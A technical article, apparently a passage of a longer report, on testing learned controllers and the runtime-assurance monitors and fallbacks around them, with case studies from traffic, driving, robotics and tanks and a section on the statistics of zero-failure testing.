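Both alternatives would also act on some harmless disturbances that the original timer ignores. The data centres in Virginia had a similar problem when they counted voltage dips. An engineer therefore has to check a new timer's setting against the same limits as the old one's.

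To find this weakness, testers should send pulses to the protection that are slightly shorter than the timer setting and separated by the shortest gaps that still reset the timer. A setpoint test with a steady signal would miss the weakness.

### One corrupted value in a traffic controller

Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, injected computing faults into a learned controller for the traffic lights at one simulated junction. In *Q-learning*, the controller stores a score for each action in each situation. This one had 256 situations, defined by the queues in each lane, and two signal phases, for a total of 512 scores. Every five seconds it chose a phase, usually the one with the higher score, and later updated that score:

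new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × (reward + 0.99 × best score in the next situation)

The team briefly disturbed the voltage of the chip running the controller until one score became infinite. The score stays infinite after the disturbance ends because the formula multiplies it by nine-tenths, which still gives infinity. The formula also spreads the error to any situation that leads to the corrupted one.

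About 20 scores, or 4 percent of the table, ended up corrupted. Total waiting time rose from about 133 seconds to about 19,500, and the average queue grew from 7 vehicles to 35. The controller did not recover during the 100-episode run, which represented more than three weeks of traffic.

The chip kept running, so an alarm that detects a dead controller would not have gone off. In effect, the voltage disturbance left a latent fault that would still be present when any later fault occurred. The result is averaged over three repeats of a deliberate attack and does not measure how often such an error would occur on its own.

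Storing three copies of the table and taking a majority vote corrected every corrupted score in 200 further attempts. The disturbance corrupted a score in 72 of those attempts and halted the chip in the other 128. A halt is easier to detect than a corrupted score, but it leaves the junction without a controller. The three copies share some inputs, such as the reward, so a wrong input could corrupt them all. Slooff and colleagues suggest rejecting infinite values before storing them, but they did not test this, and it would not stop a wrong finite value.

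Turning off learning in service would avoid the lasting damage from a faulty update, but the controller could no longer adapt. With the table fixed, the team found no voltage disturbance that reliably made the controller choose the wrong phase.

### False perceptions at a junction

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested what happens when a car's control software receives wrong information. The simulated car had to cross a one-way street through a gap between five other vehicles. The team ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with one of six types of false perception.

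Overall, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high in the runs with injection.

| False perception | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is missing | 4.92 |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 |
| A nonexistent vehicle appears | 2.23 |
| Information arrives about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.81 |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong distance | 1.46, not statistically significant |

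The study used no learned model for perception or control. The perception data came from the simulator, with some errors added in all runs, and the control software chose gaps by fixed rules. The results therefore show how much harm a false perception could do, but not how often a learned system would produce one.

The team also reports that the average closest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. That figure is doubtful, because the distance barely varied with the probability of a false perception, which ranged from 1 to 50 percent. In half of the test conditions, the simulator determined once per run whether to inject the error, so about four in five of those runs would have had no false perception. Something else may have differed between the two groups. The collision result looks sounder, since collisions varied strongly with the probability.

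The method would suit tests of simultaneous faults. If a missing vehicle and a delay acted independently, their combined odds ratio would be about 5.20 × 1.81, or 9.4. A much higher combined ratio would suggest that each error makes the other more dangerous.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

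| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Changes the classification to an unknown object and predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Changes the classification to a bicycle, first predicted to stay still and then to continue along the next lane |
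| 1.5 | Changes the classification back to an unknown object and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and begins a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 | Ends the suppression, sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It therefore kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road, much as an oscillating signal keeps resetting a timer. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

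Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have helped. The system braked hard only if it could avoid the collision within its braking limits, and by then it could not. It could also increase its deceleration by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching its maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even with immediate braking within those limits, the impact would still have been at 30 to 35 mph.

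The car's factory-fitted emergency braking might have made a much larger difference, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the results may overstate the system's benefit.

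With the factory automatic braking off, the operator was the main protection in an emergency. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB named distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision.

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. A track test with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk and an unresponsive operator would have tested this combination far better than additional ordinary driving.

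After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the impact, and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also worked with Volvo to keep the factory braking active, using different radar frequencies and a priority rule. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

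### San Francisco, 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped before or in the middle of junctions on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request remote confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the outage caused a surge of requests and a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo does not say how many requests there were or how long the cars waited.

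If remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive, the backlog reaches 600 after half an hour, and a new request waits 15 minutes. A test with one car and one dark signal would pass, because the shared remote staff would have no other requests to answer.

The stopped cars also got in each other's way. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, staff may have to move some cars before others can leave. This may be difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car separately.

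Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures and update its training for emergency crews.

The information about power cuts should reduce the number of requests in a similar outage, but it might not help if something else, such as flooding, made many cars send requests at once. Waymo could test for that by simulating the whole fleet with a limited number of remote staff, then adding a second fault such as a slow mobile network.

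### When a learned controller may cope better

A fixed controller tuned for healthy equipment may perform badly once a motor weakens or a sensor drifts. An adaptive controller might keep the system within its limits in those conditions without triggering automatic protection.

*Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) describes a method for drones that estimates the size of each fault, subtracts the estimated sensor error from the measurement and adjusts the motor command in a similar way. The effects of the faults gradually disappear if the estimates converge on the true values, but some error remains if the faults keep changing slowly. The learning-oriented controller receives the corrected measurements, so much of the fault tolerance comes from the estimator rather than from learning.

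This arrangement can also help detect hidden faults. The estimator produces a numerical estimate of the fault it is compensating for, which can trigger an alarm even while the drone flies normally.

Learning can also repair some damage, such as a wrong stored value that a fixed controller would keep until someone corrected it. In a small grid-world task, Slooff and colleagues put wrong but finite values into a simpler type of learned controller, which recovered through further learning in 84 of 127 cases but rarely recovered from infinite or undefined values.

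*Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) gives an upper bound on the error of a neural-network controller that adapts after a fault. One part of the bound shrinks over time in proportion to e^(−αt/2), and the other part remains. Adding a module that estimates the severity of the fault can lower the bound further.

How fast the controller recovers matters for any protection above it. If α is 2 per second, the shrinking part falls to 37 percent of its starting value after one second and 5 percent after three, so a one-second persistence timer could shut the system down while the controller was still recovering. To find out whether the learned controller does better than the fixed one, testers need to run both through the same faults with the real protection settings and count the needless and missed trips.

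## Testing the monitor and fallback around a learned controller

Engineers often surround a learned controller with a layer that acts earlier than an ordinary trip. A *monitor* checks each command from the learned controller and, if necessary, gives control to a simpler, trusted *fallback controller* early enough for the fallback to recover the system. Engineers call this *runtime assurance*, and its best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*.

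According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant for testing new controllers safely on critical systems and for updating control software while it was running. It suits learned controllers because nobody has to prove that the learned part is correct. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as letting the learned controller control the system only while the safety conditions hold. Safety then depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so tests have to show that these still work when something else has already failed.

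### How control changes hands

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, used Simplex on a wheeled robot that must stay within one metre of its path. The system repeats these steps every 50 milliseconds:

1. The learned controller proposes a speed and a turning rate.
2. The monitor predicts the robot's position and heading if it follows that command.
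3. The monitor checks whether the fallback, starting from there, could return the robot to the path without straying more than a metre.
4. If it could, the command goes to the motors. If not, the switch gives the motors to the fallback.
5. The fallback keeps control until the robot is in a smaller region close to the path. Then the learned controller resumes.

A fixed setpoint on distance could not do the same, because a robot 60 centimetres from the path and heading back may be safer than one 40 centimetres away and heading outwards.

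### The recoverable region

The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on. It is smaller than the set of acceptable states. A tank with a limit of 100 °C is still acceptable at 99 °C, but if it is heating quickly, no fallback can act in time.

Let S be the set of acceptable states and D the set of conditions that the designers allowed for, such as slopes, loads or weather. A state x₀ is in the recoverable region R if:

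with the fallback in control from x₀, x(t) is in S for every t ≥ 0 and every condition in D

The monitor then allows a command only if R contains the predicted next state. Jäger and colleagues also require the system to settle into a target region, so that the fallback can eventually hand control back.

The analysis accounts for coincident faults through D. If D includes only healthy equipment, the monitor may approve a state from which a fallback with a weak motor cannot recover. The robot's monitor already accounts for variation in path curvature. It has a separate region for each range of curvature and uses only the states that lie in every region that might apply during the robot's recovery. Designers could treat a weakened motor as one more condition, which would shrink the region and make the monitor intervene more often.

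Some interventions are unnecessary even when the equipment is healthy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a common type of check tests only whether the fallback could take over after one more control interval. Such a check can reject a command even though a later handover would have been safe, which reduces performance but not safety.

### The time budget for a handover

In a hypothetical example, a learned controller keeps a tank at 80 °C by adjusting a heater and a cooling valve. The tank must not exceed 100 °C. The fallback opens the valve fully, which cools the tank even with the heater at full power.

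The temperature keeps rising while the sensor responds, the monitor confirms the reading, the switch changes over and the valve moves. It then overshoots a little before the cooling takes full effect. If r is the fastest rise and O the overshoot, the margin M between the monitor's setpoint and the limit must satisfy:

M ≥ r × (sensing + confirmation + switching + actuation delays) + O

Suppose the temperature can rise by 2 °C per second and the overshoot is 4 °C. The delays are 0.5 seconds for sensing, 1 second for confirmation, 0.2 seconds for switching and 0.8 seconds for actuation, which add up to 2.5 seconds. The margin must be at least 2 × 2.5 + 4 = 9 °C, so the monitor's setpoint is 91 °C. The table shows what happens after a controller fault closes the valve, first with a healthy sensor and then with one whose readings are delayed by a further 2 seconds.

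| Event | Healthy sensor | Late sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The learned controller closes the valve | 0 s, at 80 °C | 0 s, at 80 °C |
| The tank reaches 91 °C | 5.5 s | 5.5 s |
| The reading reaches 91 °C | 6.0 s, at 92 °C | 8.0 s, at 96 °C |
| The monitor orders the handover | 7.0 s, at 94 °C | 9.0 s, at 98 °C |
| The fallback has control | 7.2 s, at 94.4 °C | 9.2 s, at 98.4 °C |
| The valve is open | 8.0 s, at 96 °C | 10.0 s, at 100 °C |
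| Highest temperature | 100 °C | 104 °C |

With the late sensor, the margin has to be 2 × 4.5 + 4 = 13 °C. A monitor with a 9 °C margin passes both single-fault tests, because a late reading does no harm while the tank stays at 80 °C, but it fails when both faults are present.

Smoothing a noisy signal also adds delay. A simple filter with a time constant of one second lags a steady rise of 2 °C per second by 2 °C. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) proves that, for a general class of safety controllers, filtering the input signal without correcting for the lag can keep the controller from acting until the system has crossed its boundary.

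The monitor's own calculations also take time. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) states that in mobile networks, the total time to make, check and carry out a decision must fit within one control period. This was easy for the wheeled robot, whose monitor needed an average of 0.03 milliseconds, and at worst 4.1, of each 50-millisecond control period.

### A budget that was too short on real hardware

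*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes one common method, in which the margin equals the fastest rate of change multiplied by a single time step. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the tank's margin would be only 0.2 °C, which covers the time between two checks but none of the other delays.

Jäger and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out those delays. They reversed the turning command for short periods, so that the robot steered away from the path, and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. The table gives the robot's largest distance from the path in metres. The limit was 1 metre.

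| Look-ahead | Idealised simulation | Detailed simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 250 milliseconds | | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 500 milliseconds | | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 750 milliseconds | | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The idealised simulation used the same equations as the monitor, and a look-ahead of one control period passed in all 4,000 runs. The detailed simulation added wheel slip and sensor noise, but its results for a 500-millisecond look-ahead were still too optimistic for the real robot.

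The robot's failures at 500 milliseconds all occurred when the monitor could choose between two fallbacks, a feature meant to improve recovery. One fallback recovers from more states and the other recovers faster. The robot stayed within a metre in all 86 interventions with only one fallback available, but went too far in 3 of 43 with both. In those 3, control passed directly to the faster fallback. Adding a fallback therefore also adds handovers that need their own tests.

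The team then put a neural network in control on an urban track, with a look-ahead of 600 milliseconds. Three runs had three brief interventions in total, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres. This is encouraging, but the fault tests on the circular track did not include a 600-millisecond look-ahead, which lies between a setting that failed and one that did not. The injected faults also affected only the command, and a late position reading at the same time might require a longer look-ahead.

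### Pairs of faults that defeat the design

When the controller and the monitor share a sensor, a late reading can both create a danger and delay the handover to the fallback. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the standard arrangement, in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists fresh measurements with justified error bounds among a safety filter's requirements.

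The monitor can reject readings with old timestamps and hand over to the fallback when no fresh one arrives. This catches a slow network, but not a temperature probe coated in deposits, whose readings lag the true temperature even though their timestamps are current. A second probe of a different type would be a better defence.

**A fallback may need the failed actuator.** If the tank's valve sticks closed, the fallback cannot cool the tank any better than the learned controller could. *RAYA* (2026) gives a related example from small drones with a motor loss that their controllers' models did not include. Three conventional or safety-constrained controllers completed none of their flights, while RAYA, which uses a learned estimate of whether the drone can still recover, completed all five. Completing a flight did not always mean staying safe, because in one of the five the drone touched the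 floor and carried on.

A fallback can avoid the problem by not depending on the part that may be faulty. *LeLaR* (2025) reports the first use in orbit of an AI-based controller to point a satellite. The satellite turns by changing the speed of its reaction wheels, which sometimes took up to about 20 seconds to start, according to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026). The monitor was designed to respond by stopping commands to the wheels and later cutting their power, which would work even if a wheel did not respond. But the monitor never had to intervene in the reported experiments, so they did not test it.

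If the switch returns control as soon as the reading drops below the setpoint, a persistent controller fault and a noisy sensor can make it chatter, meaning that it alternates between the two controllers. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that many fallback designs assume that faults are detected instantly, but real sensor faults are often gradual or ambiguous and cause late reactions or chattering.

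The usual remedy is a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it, often with a minimum time between the two. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses such a minimum for its robot. In a mobile network, *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) estimated that a change took about 7 seconds to pass through the control loop and set the minimum at 8 seconds. Its test program would not start if the minimum was below the estimated delay, a good precaution other testers could copy. For a fallback, the minimum should apply only to giving control back. If it also delayed the switch to the fallback, an 8-second minimum would add 16 °C to the tank's peak temperature.

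**A monitor that loses power with the controller.** *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and fallback run in every control cycle. *AVD* (Chandra, Thareja and George, 2026) describes a remotely driven wheelchair with a separate safety controller. The main computer sends it a signal ten times a second. After half a second without a signal, the safety controller should put the drive in neutral, then apply the brake a second later.

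The two computers on the prototype still share power and wiring. The design also does not fully protect against a failure of the safety controller itself, because an output stuck "on" could keep the motors enabled. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their table covers ten fault cases one at a time, and the team has not yet tested most of the responses it specifies.

### A test matrix for the tank

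The following matrix is an original illustration for the tank and does not appear in any standard or published test programme. It combines the controller fault, a closed valve, with each of four other faults. The monitor has a 9 °C margin, and a watchdog gives control to the fallback if the monitor sends no signal for half a second.

| Other fault | If it comes first | If the controller fault comes first | Pass criterion, besides a peak of 100 °C or less |
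|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads 2 s late | The peak is 104 °C | The peak is 104 °C if the delay begins before the reading reaches 91 °C | The monitor orders the handover before the tank passes 94 °C |
| The monitor stops | The fallback already has control when the controller fault begins | The peak is 100.8 °C if the monitor stops at 6.9 s | The fallback has control within 0.7 s |
| The valve sticks | It sticks half open, so the controller fault has no effect | It sticks closed, so the fallback cannot cool the tank | A separate breaker cuts the heater |
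| The shared power supply fails | A spring opens the valve before the controller fault begins | A spring opens the valve during the rise | The fallback still has control when power returns |

Each pair needs ten runs. The other fault begins an hour before the controller fault in one run, a second before it in another, and at the same time in a third. In the other seven, it begins 5.9, 6.1, 6.9, 7.1, 7.3, 7.9 or 8.1 seconds after the controller fault, just before or after a step in the handover. Adding one run for each of the five faults alone and one with no fault brings the total to 46.

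The run in which the monitor stops at 6.9 seconds shows why the timing has to be so fine. Stopping the monitor early enough does no harm, because the watchdog hands over sooner than the monitor would have. At 6.9 seconds, the monitor was 0.1 seconds from ordering the handover, but the watchdog needs 0.5 seconds. The extra 0.4 seconds adds 0.8 °C. The fallback has control within 0.7 seconds, so the run meets its timing criterion but still exceeds the temperature limit.

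The valve's test results depend on the order of the faults. If testers always make the valve stick first, while the tank is running normally, they will miss the dangerous case.

How the sensor delay begins also affects the peak temperature. At 6.9 seconds the reading is 92.8 °C. If the test rig then starts supplying values from 2 seconds earlier, the reading jumps back to 88.8 °C, which resets the confirmation timer and leads to a peak of 104 °C. A real network that slows down would more likely hold the last value it delivered. The timer would then finish on time, and the peak would be 100 °C. Testers need to find out which the real equipment does.

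The run at 7.1 seconds checks whether the handover order seals in, because otherwise a reading that jumps back below 91 °C could cancel it. In every run, testers should take the true temperature from the simulation or a separate instrument, since a late sensor would also distort the test result.

A 13 °C margin would fix the late-sensor failures, but it would put the setpoint at 87 °C, only 7 °C above the normal temperature. The margin would not help with a stuck valve.

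### Replacing the learned controller with a worst-case source

Testers should repeat the test matrix with the learned controller replaced by a program that sends the most dangerous commands the equipment can carry out. For the tank, this program might hold the temperature just below the setpoint with the heater at full power and the valve open, then close the valve. It should also send missing and infinite values, and commands that move the reading back and forth across the setpoint. Engineers can write the program by hand or use a search algorithm to find the commands.

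Suppose the trained controller never caused a rise faster than 2 °C per second, and the designers used that rate as r. The real maximum, with the heater at full power, might be 3 °C per second. The peak would then be 91 + 3 × 2.5 + 4 = 102.5 °C, even with a healthy sensor and no more overshoot than before. Further tests of the trained controller would not have revealed this, because it never produced the faster rise.

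The two errors also make each other worse, because the margin depends on the rate multiplied by the delay.

| | Rise of 2 °C per second | Rise of 3 °C per second |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of 2.5 seconds | 9 °C | 11.5 °C |
| Delay of 4.5 seconds | 13 °C | 17.5 °C |

The late sensor adds 4 °C to the required margin and the faster rise adds 2.5 °C, but together they add 8.5 °C. Measuring each effect separately and adding the results would give a margin 2 °C too small.

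If the monitor and fallback pass with the worst-case command source, the result doesn't depend on how the learned controller behaves, so it should still hold after retraining. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) aims for such a guarantee. It covers command sources that know the system's state and keep proposing commands until the monitor accepts one. It also derives limits on what any monitor can guarantee when it cannot observe the full state, for example because sensor data arrives late.

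A test that uses worst-case commands may fail because of commands that the trained model would never send. Widening the safety margin to cover all of them could make the system impractical. Testers still need to run the trained model to find out how often the monitor intervenes in ordinary use.

The worst-case source should also attack limits that the monitor does not check. It could open the valve until the tank freezes, which a monitor for high temperature would not detect. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) injected commands that made a simulated car skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or waste its fuel. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs, because its recoverable region did not include mission limits. The car completed its mission 44 percent of the time, the same as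 with no monitor. A monitor that also checked the mission raised this to 73 percent.

### Replayed commands in Synergistic Simplex

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) used simulation to test a safety layer around a learned driving model. The safety layer uses laser measurements and a geometric method guaranteed to detect obstacles above a minimum height that depends on their distance. The designers use this guarantee to calculate a speed from which the car can always stop in time.

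An earlier design, Perception Simplex, brakes whenever the learned model misses an obstacle that the safety layer classifies as critical. It has no lane information, so it may also stop for an obstacle beside the car's lane. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the learned model's lane estimates. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and does not respond to anything farther away.

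To inject a fault, the team recorded the learned model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present. The car then drove as if the model had not seen the obstacle. Each system received the same faulty commands, so any difference in the results came from the safety layer. The team ran each system ten times for each obstacle position.

| | Learned model alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
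|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Average time for completed routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

The lane information removed most of the unnecessary emergency stops without causing a collision. With either safety layer, the car never completed a route that had an obstacle in its own lane, because each run ended once the car braked to a halt. In a separate simulator, the safety layer reported the missed obstacle to a route planner instead of only braking, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

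The replayed commands represent one type of fault, a missed obstacle. They came from normal driving, so they are not worst-case commands. The experiments also assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and brakes, and correct lane estimates, so they did not combine the missed obstacle with a fault in the sensors, brakes or lane estimates. A laser sensor dropout would be an obvious fault to add, because both the learned model and the safety layer use laser data.

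A lane error is the more interesting case, because the new design creates a path for it to reach the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues analyse this mathematically. Let a be the chance that a lane error causes a failure by itself, b the chance that a missed obstacle does so without a safety layer, and c the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. When both errors are present, the chance of failure is:

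- a with Perception Simplex
- a + (1 − a)bc with Synergistic Simplex
- a + (1 − a)b with the learned model alone

The paper calls the added risk marginal, but its size depends on a, b and c. If a is 0.1, b is 0.9 and c is 0.5, the three results are 10, about 50 and 91 percent. The team correctly argues that the case lies outside the guarantee of either design, and adds that lane errors are dangerous anyway. But one learned model produced both the lane and obstacle estimates from the same camera and laser inputs. The analysis calls the estimates independent because neither feeds into the other, but low sun or a dirty lens could still degrade both.

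The same simulator could test this. Testers would put the obstacle in the car's lane, replay the empty-road commands and shift the lane estimate by one lane. They would need to run the test with both safety layers and compare the results with those for each error alone.

### Late and noisy readings in a humanoid robot

In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) injected sensor faults just before the safety check. Their simulated humanoid robot had to reach a goal without touching obstacles, while a safety filter corrected its movements. They added random noise to the distances the filter received, or gave it readings up to ten simulation steps old. They left the simulated robot and obstacles unchanged, so they could count collisions from the true distances.

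The filters ranked differently under noise than under delay. One filter, which pushes the robot away from obstacles as if by a repulsive force, had sharply more collisions with low and medium noise but the fewest when the readings were late. Another, which chooses movements that keep a safety score within bounds, handled noise better but had the most collisions at the longest delay. A team that tested only one fault could therefore have chosen the wrong filter for a robot that faces the other.

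Ghosh and colleagues call these results preliminary. The study covers one robot task with few repeats and does not combine noise with delay. Some runs repeatedly produced the message "No Solution", which suggests that the filter could find no movement that met all its constraints, but the team did not count these messages. The filter has no verified correction in such cases, so a fault test should record each one along with the command the robot received instead.

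## How much evidence is enough, and when to test again

The humanoid robot study repeated each test only a few times. A few runs can reveal a weakness, but they can't show that protection fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Showing that takes thousands of runs that resemble real demands, and the evidence may no longer apply after the system changes.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of demands, and testers draw each run independently from the real mix of demands. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

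(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. For 99 percent confidence it becomes 4.6.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean runs for 95 percent confidence | Clean runs for 99 percent confidence | Time for the 95 percent runs, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 7 months |

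A system worse than the bound would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing. The chance that the system meets the claim also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent.

The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain had a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands for its hardwired secondary protection. Showing that the system meets this target with 99 percent confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands, according to Salako and Zhao (2022) in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. This range is consistent with the table. The plant's software-based primary protection had an easier target of 1 in 1,000.

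A single failure in 3,000 runs weakens the result considerably, raising the bound to about 1 in 630. If the developers then fix the fault, they have a different system, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence from a clean test record. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may already have calibrated a system to pass the test. If they try ten versions, each with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 demands, and give each version a fresh set of 3,000 runs, the chance that at least one passes without a failure is about 40 percent. Reporting only that version's clean record would be misleading.

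Random runs also contain few coincident faults. If 1 percent of real demands involve two faults, 3,000 runs will include only about 30 such demands. If the system passes all 30, testers can conclude only that it fails on fewer than about one in ten two-fault demands. They can lower that bound to 1 in 1,000 if the system also passes a separate set of 3,000 demands that all involve two faults. But they then need to know which pairs of faults occur in service, how often, and how far apart in time.

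### When the runs are too much alike

The 3/n bound assumes that one result says nothing about the next. Salako and Zhao use a model that drops this assumption. Let x be the overall failure rate and λ the chance that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. The chance of n clean runs is then:

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the runs are independent and the chance of n clean runs is (1 − x)ⁿ. If x is 1 in 1,000 and λ is 0.9, failures come in streaks of ten on average. The system would then pass 3,000 runs about 74 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if the runs were independent. Testers would need about 30,000 clean runs for the confidence that 3,000 independent runs would give. If λ is 1 and x is unchanged, the chance of a clean record is 99.9 percent however many runs there are.

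Results can cluster because a series of similar inputs triggers the same weakness, or because the tests are easier than real operation. The checking program may also miss failures.

Salako and Zhao also calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify after allowing a 5 percent chance that the results are positively correlated. This confidence rises with the first clean tests, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean record eventually becomes stronger evidence of a test that cannot fail than of a reliable system. The calculation is a deliberate worst case that assigns the whole 5 percent chance to systems that miss the target. Their preliminary results suggest that the effect is much smaller if the assessor allows some probability that the software has no faults.

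That exception is little help with a learned component. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the British nuclear regulator, considers it effectively impossible to eliminate every error from such a component. It is more practical to check the test itself by putting known faults into the system and confirming that some runs fail.

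### What searches and chosen scenarios show

According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a statistical bound is possible only if each test case has the same chance of appearing in the test as in real operation. Hand-picked scenarios don't meet this condition. The 46 runs in the tank's test matrix would give a bound of about 6 percent if they were random draws, but they were hand-picked, so they show only how the system behaves in those 46 situations.

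An adaptive search also breaks the condition, because each result influences the next run. If a program looking for failures completes 3,000 runs without finding one, that may be better evidence than 3,000 clean random runs, but 2,900 of the program's runs could have been clustered around one harmless near miss. Testers can measure how well a search finds flaws by planting known ones. If it finds 18 of 20, it will probably find many similar flaws, although planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

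Searches are better for disproving claims. One failing run shows that a combination is dangerous, whatever its probability, and gives engineers something to fix. Testing chosen scenarios can also settle a question completely when there are few enough cases to try them all, as TEPCO did with its control rods.

Every fix restarts the count, so developers should search for failures, fix what they find and freeze the design before they begin the random runs.

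### What should trigger new tests

With conventional protection, engineers work out which parts a change affects and retest those. In its 1996 letter on logic circuits, the NRC likewise asked owners to test a changed function in full. This approach depends on tracing a change's effects correctly, and the wiring error at Ascó shows that engineers can make mistakes in the tracing even with a few wires.

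Tracing is much harder for a learned component. Adelard points out that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the resulting model. It concludes that changing any input to the training process will probably require complete revalidation. Changes elsewhere in the system matter too, because they can make the old training and test data unrepresentative.

The table applies this reasoning to the changes most likely to affect protection.

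| Change | Why old results may not apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's response may change for any input | The whole model, on fresh random runs as well as the old failures |
| A different sensor | Its delay, noise and drift may differ from those in training | The model with the new signal, and the timing of any handover |
| A new timer or setpoint | The controller may have adapted to the old value | The timing tests, the controller's behaviour near the limit and the frequency of demands |
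| New operating conditions | The old runs came from a different mix of demands | Random runs from the new mix, and the fallback's ability to recover |

The row for timers and setpoints differs most from ordinary practice. After changing a relay's setpoint, staff normally test the relay and the action it triggers. If a learned controller trained with the old setpoint, they should also check whether the controller now triggers protection more often or keeps resetting the timer.

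Operating conditions can change without anyone deciding to change them, and this can raise a system's failure rate. Suppose a system never fails on ordinary demands but fails on 5 percent of those with two faults. If such demands make up 1 percent of the total, it fails on average once in 2,000 demands. If ageing equipment raises their share to 5 percent, the same system fails once in 400. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), suggests automated monitoring for this kind of drift.

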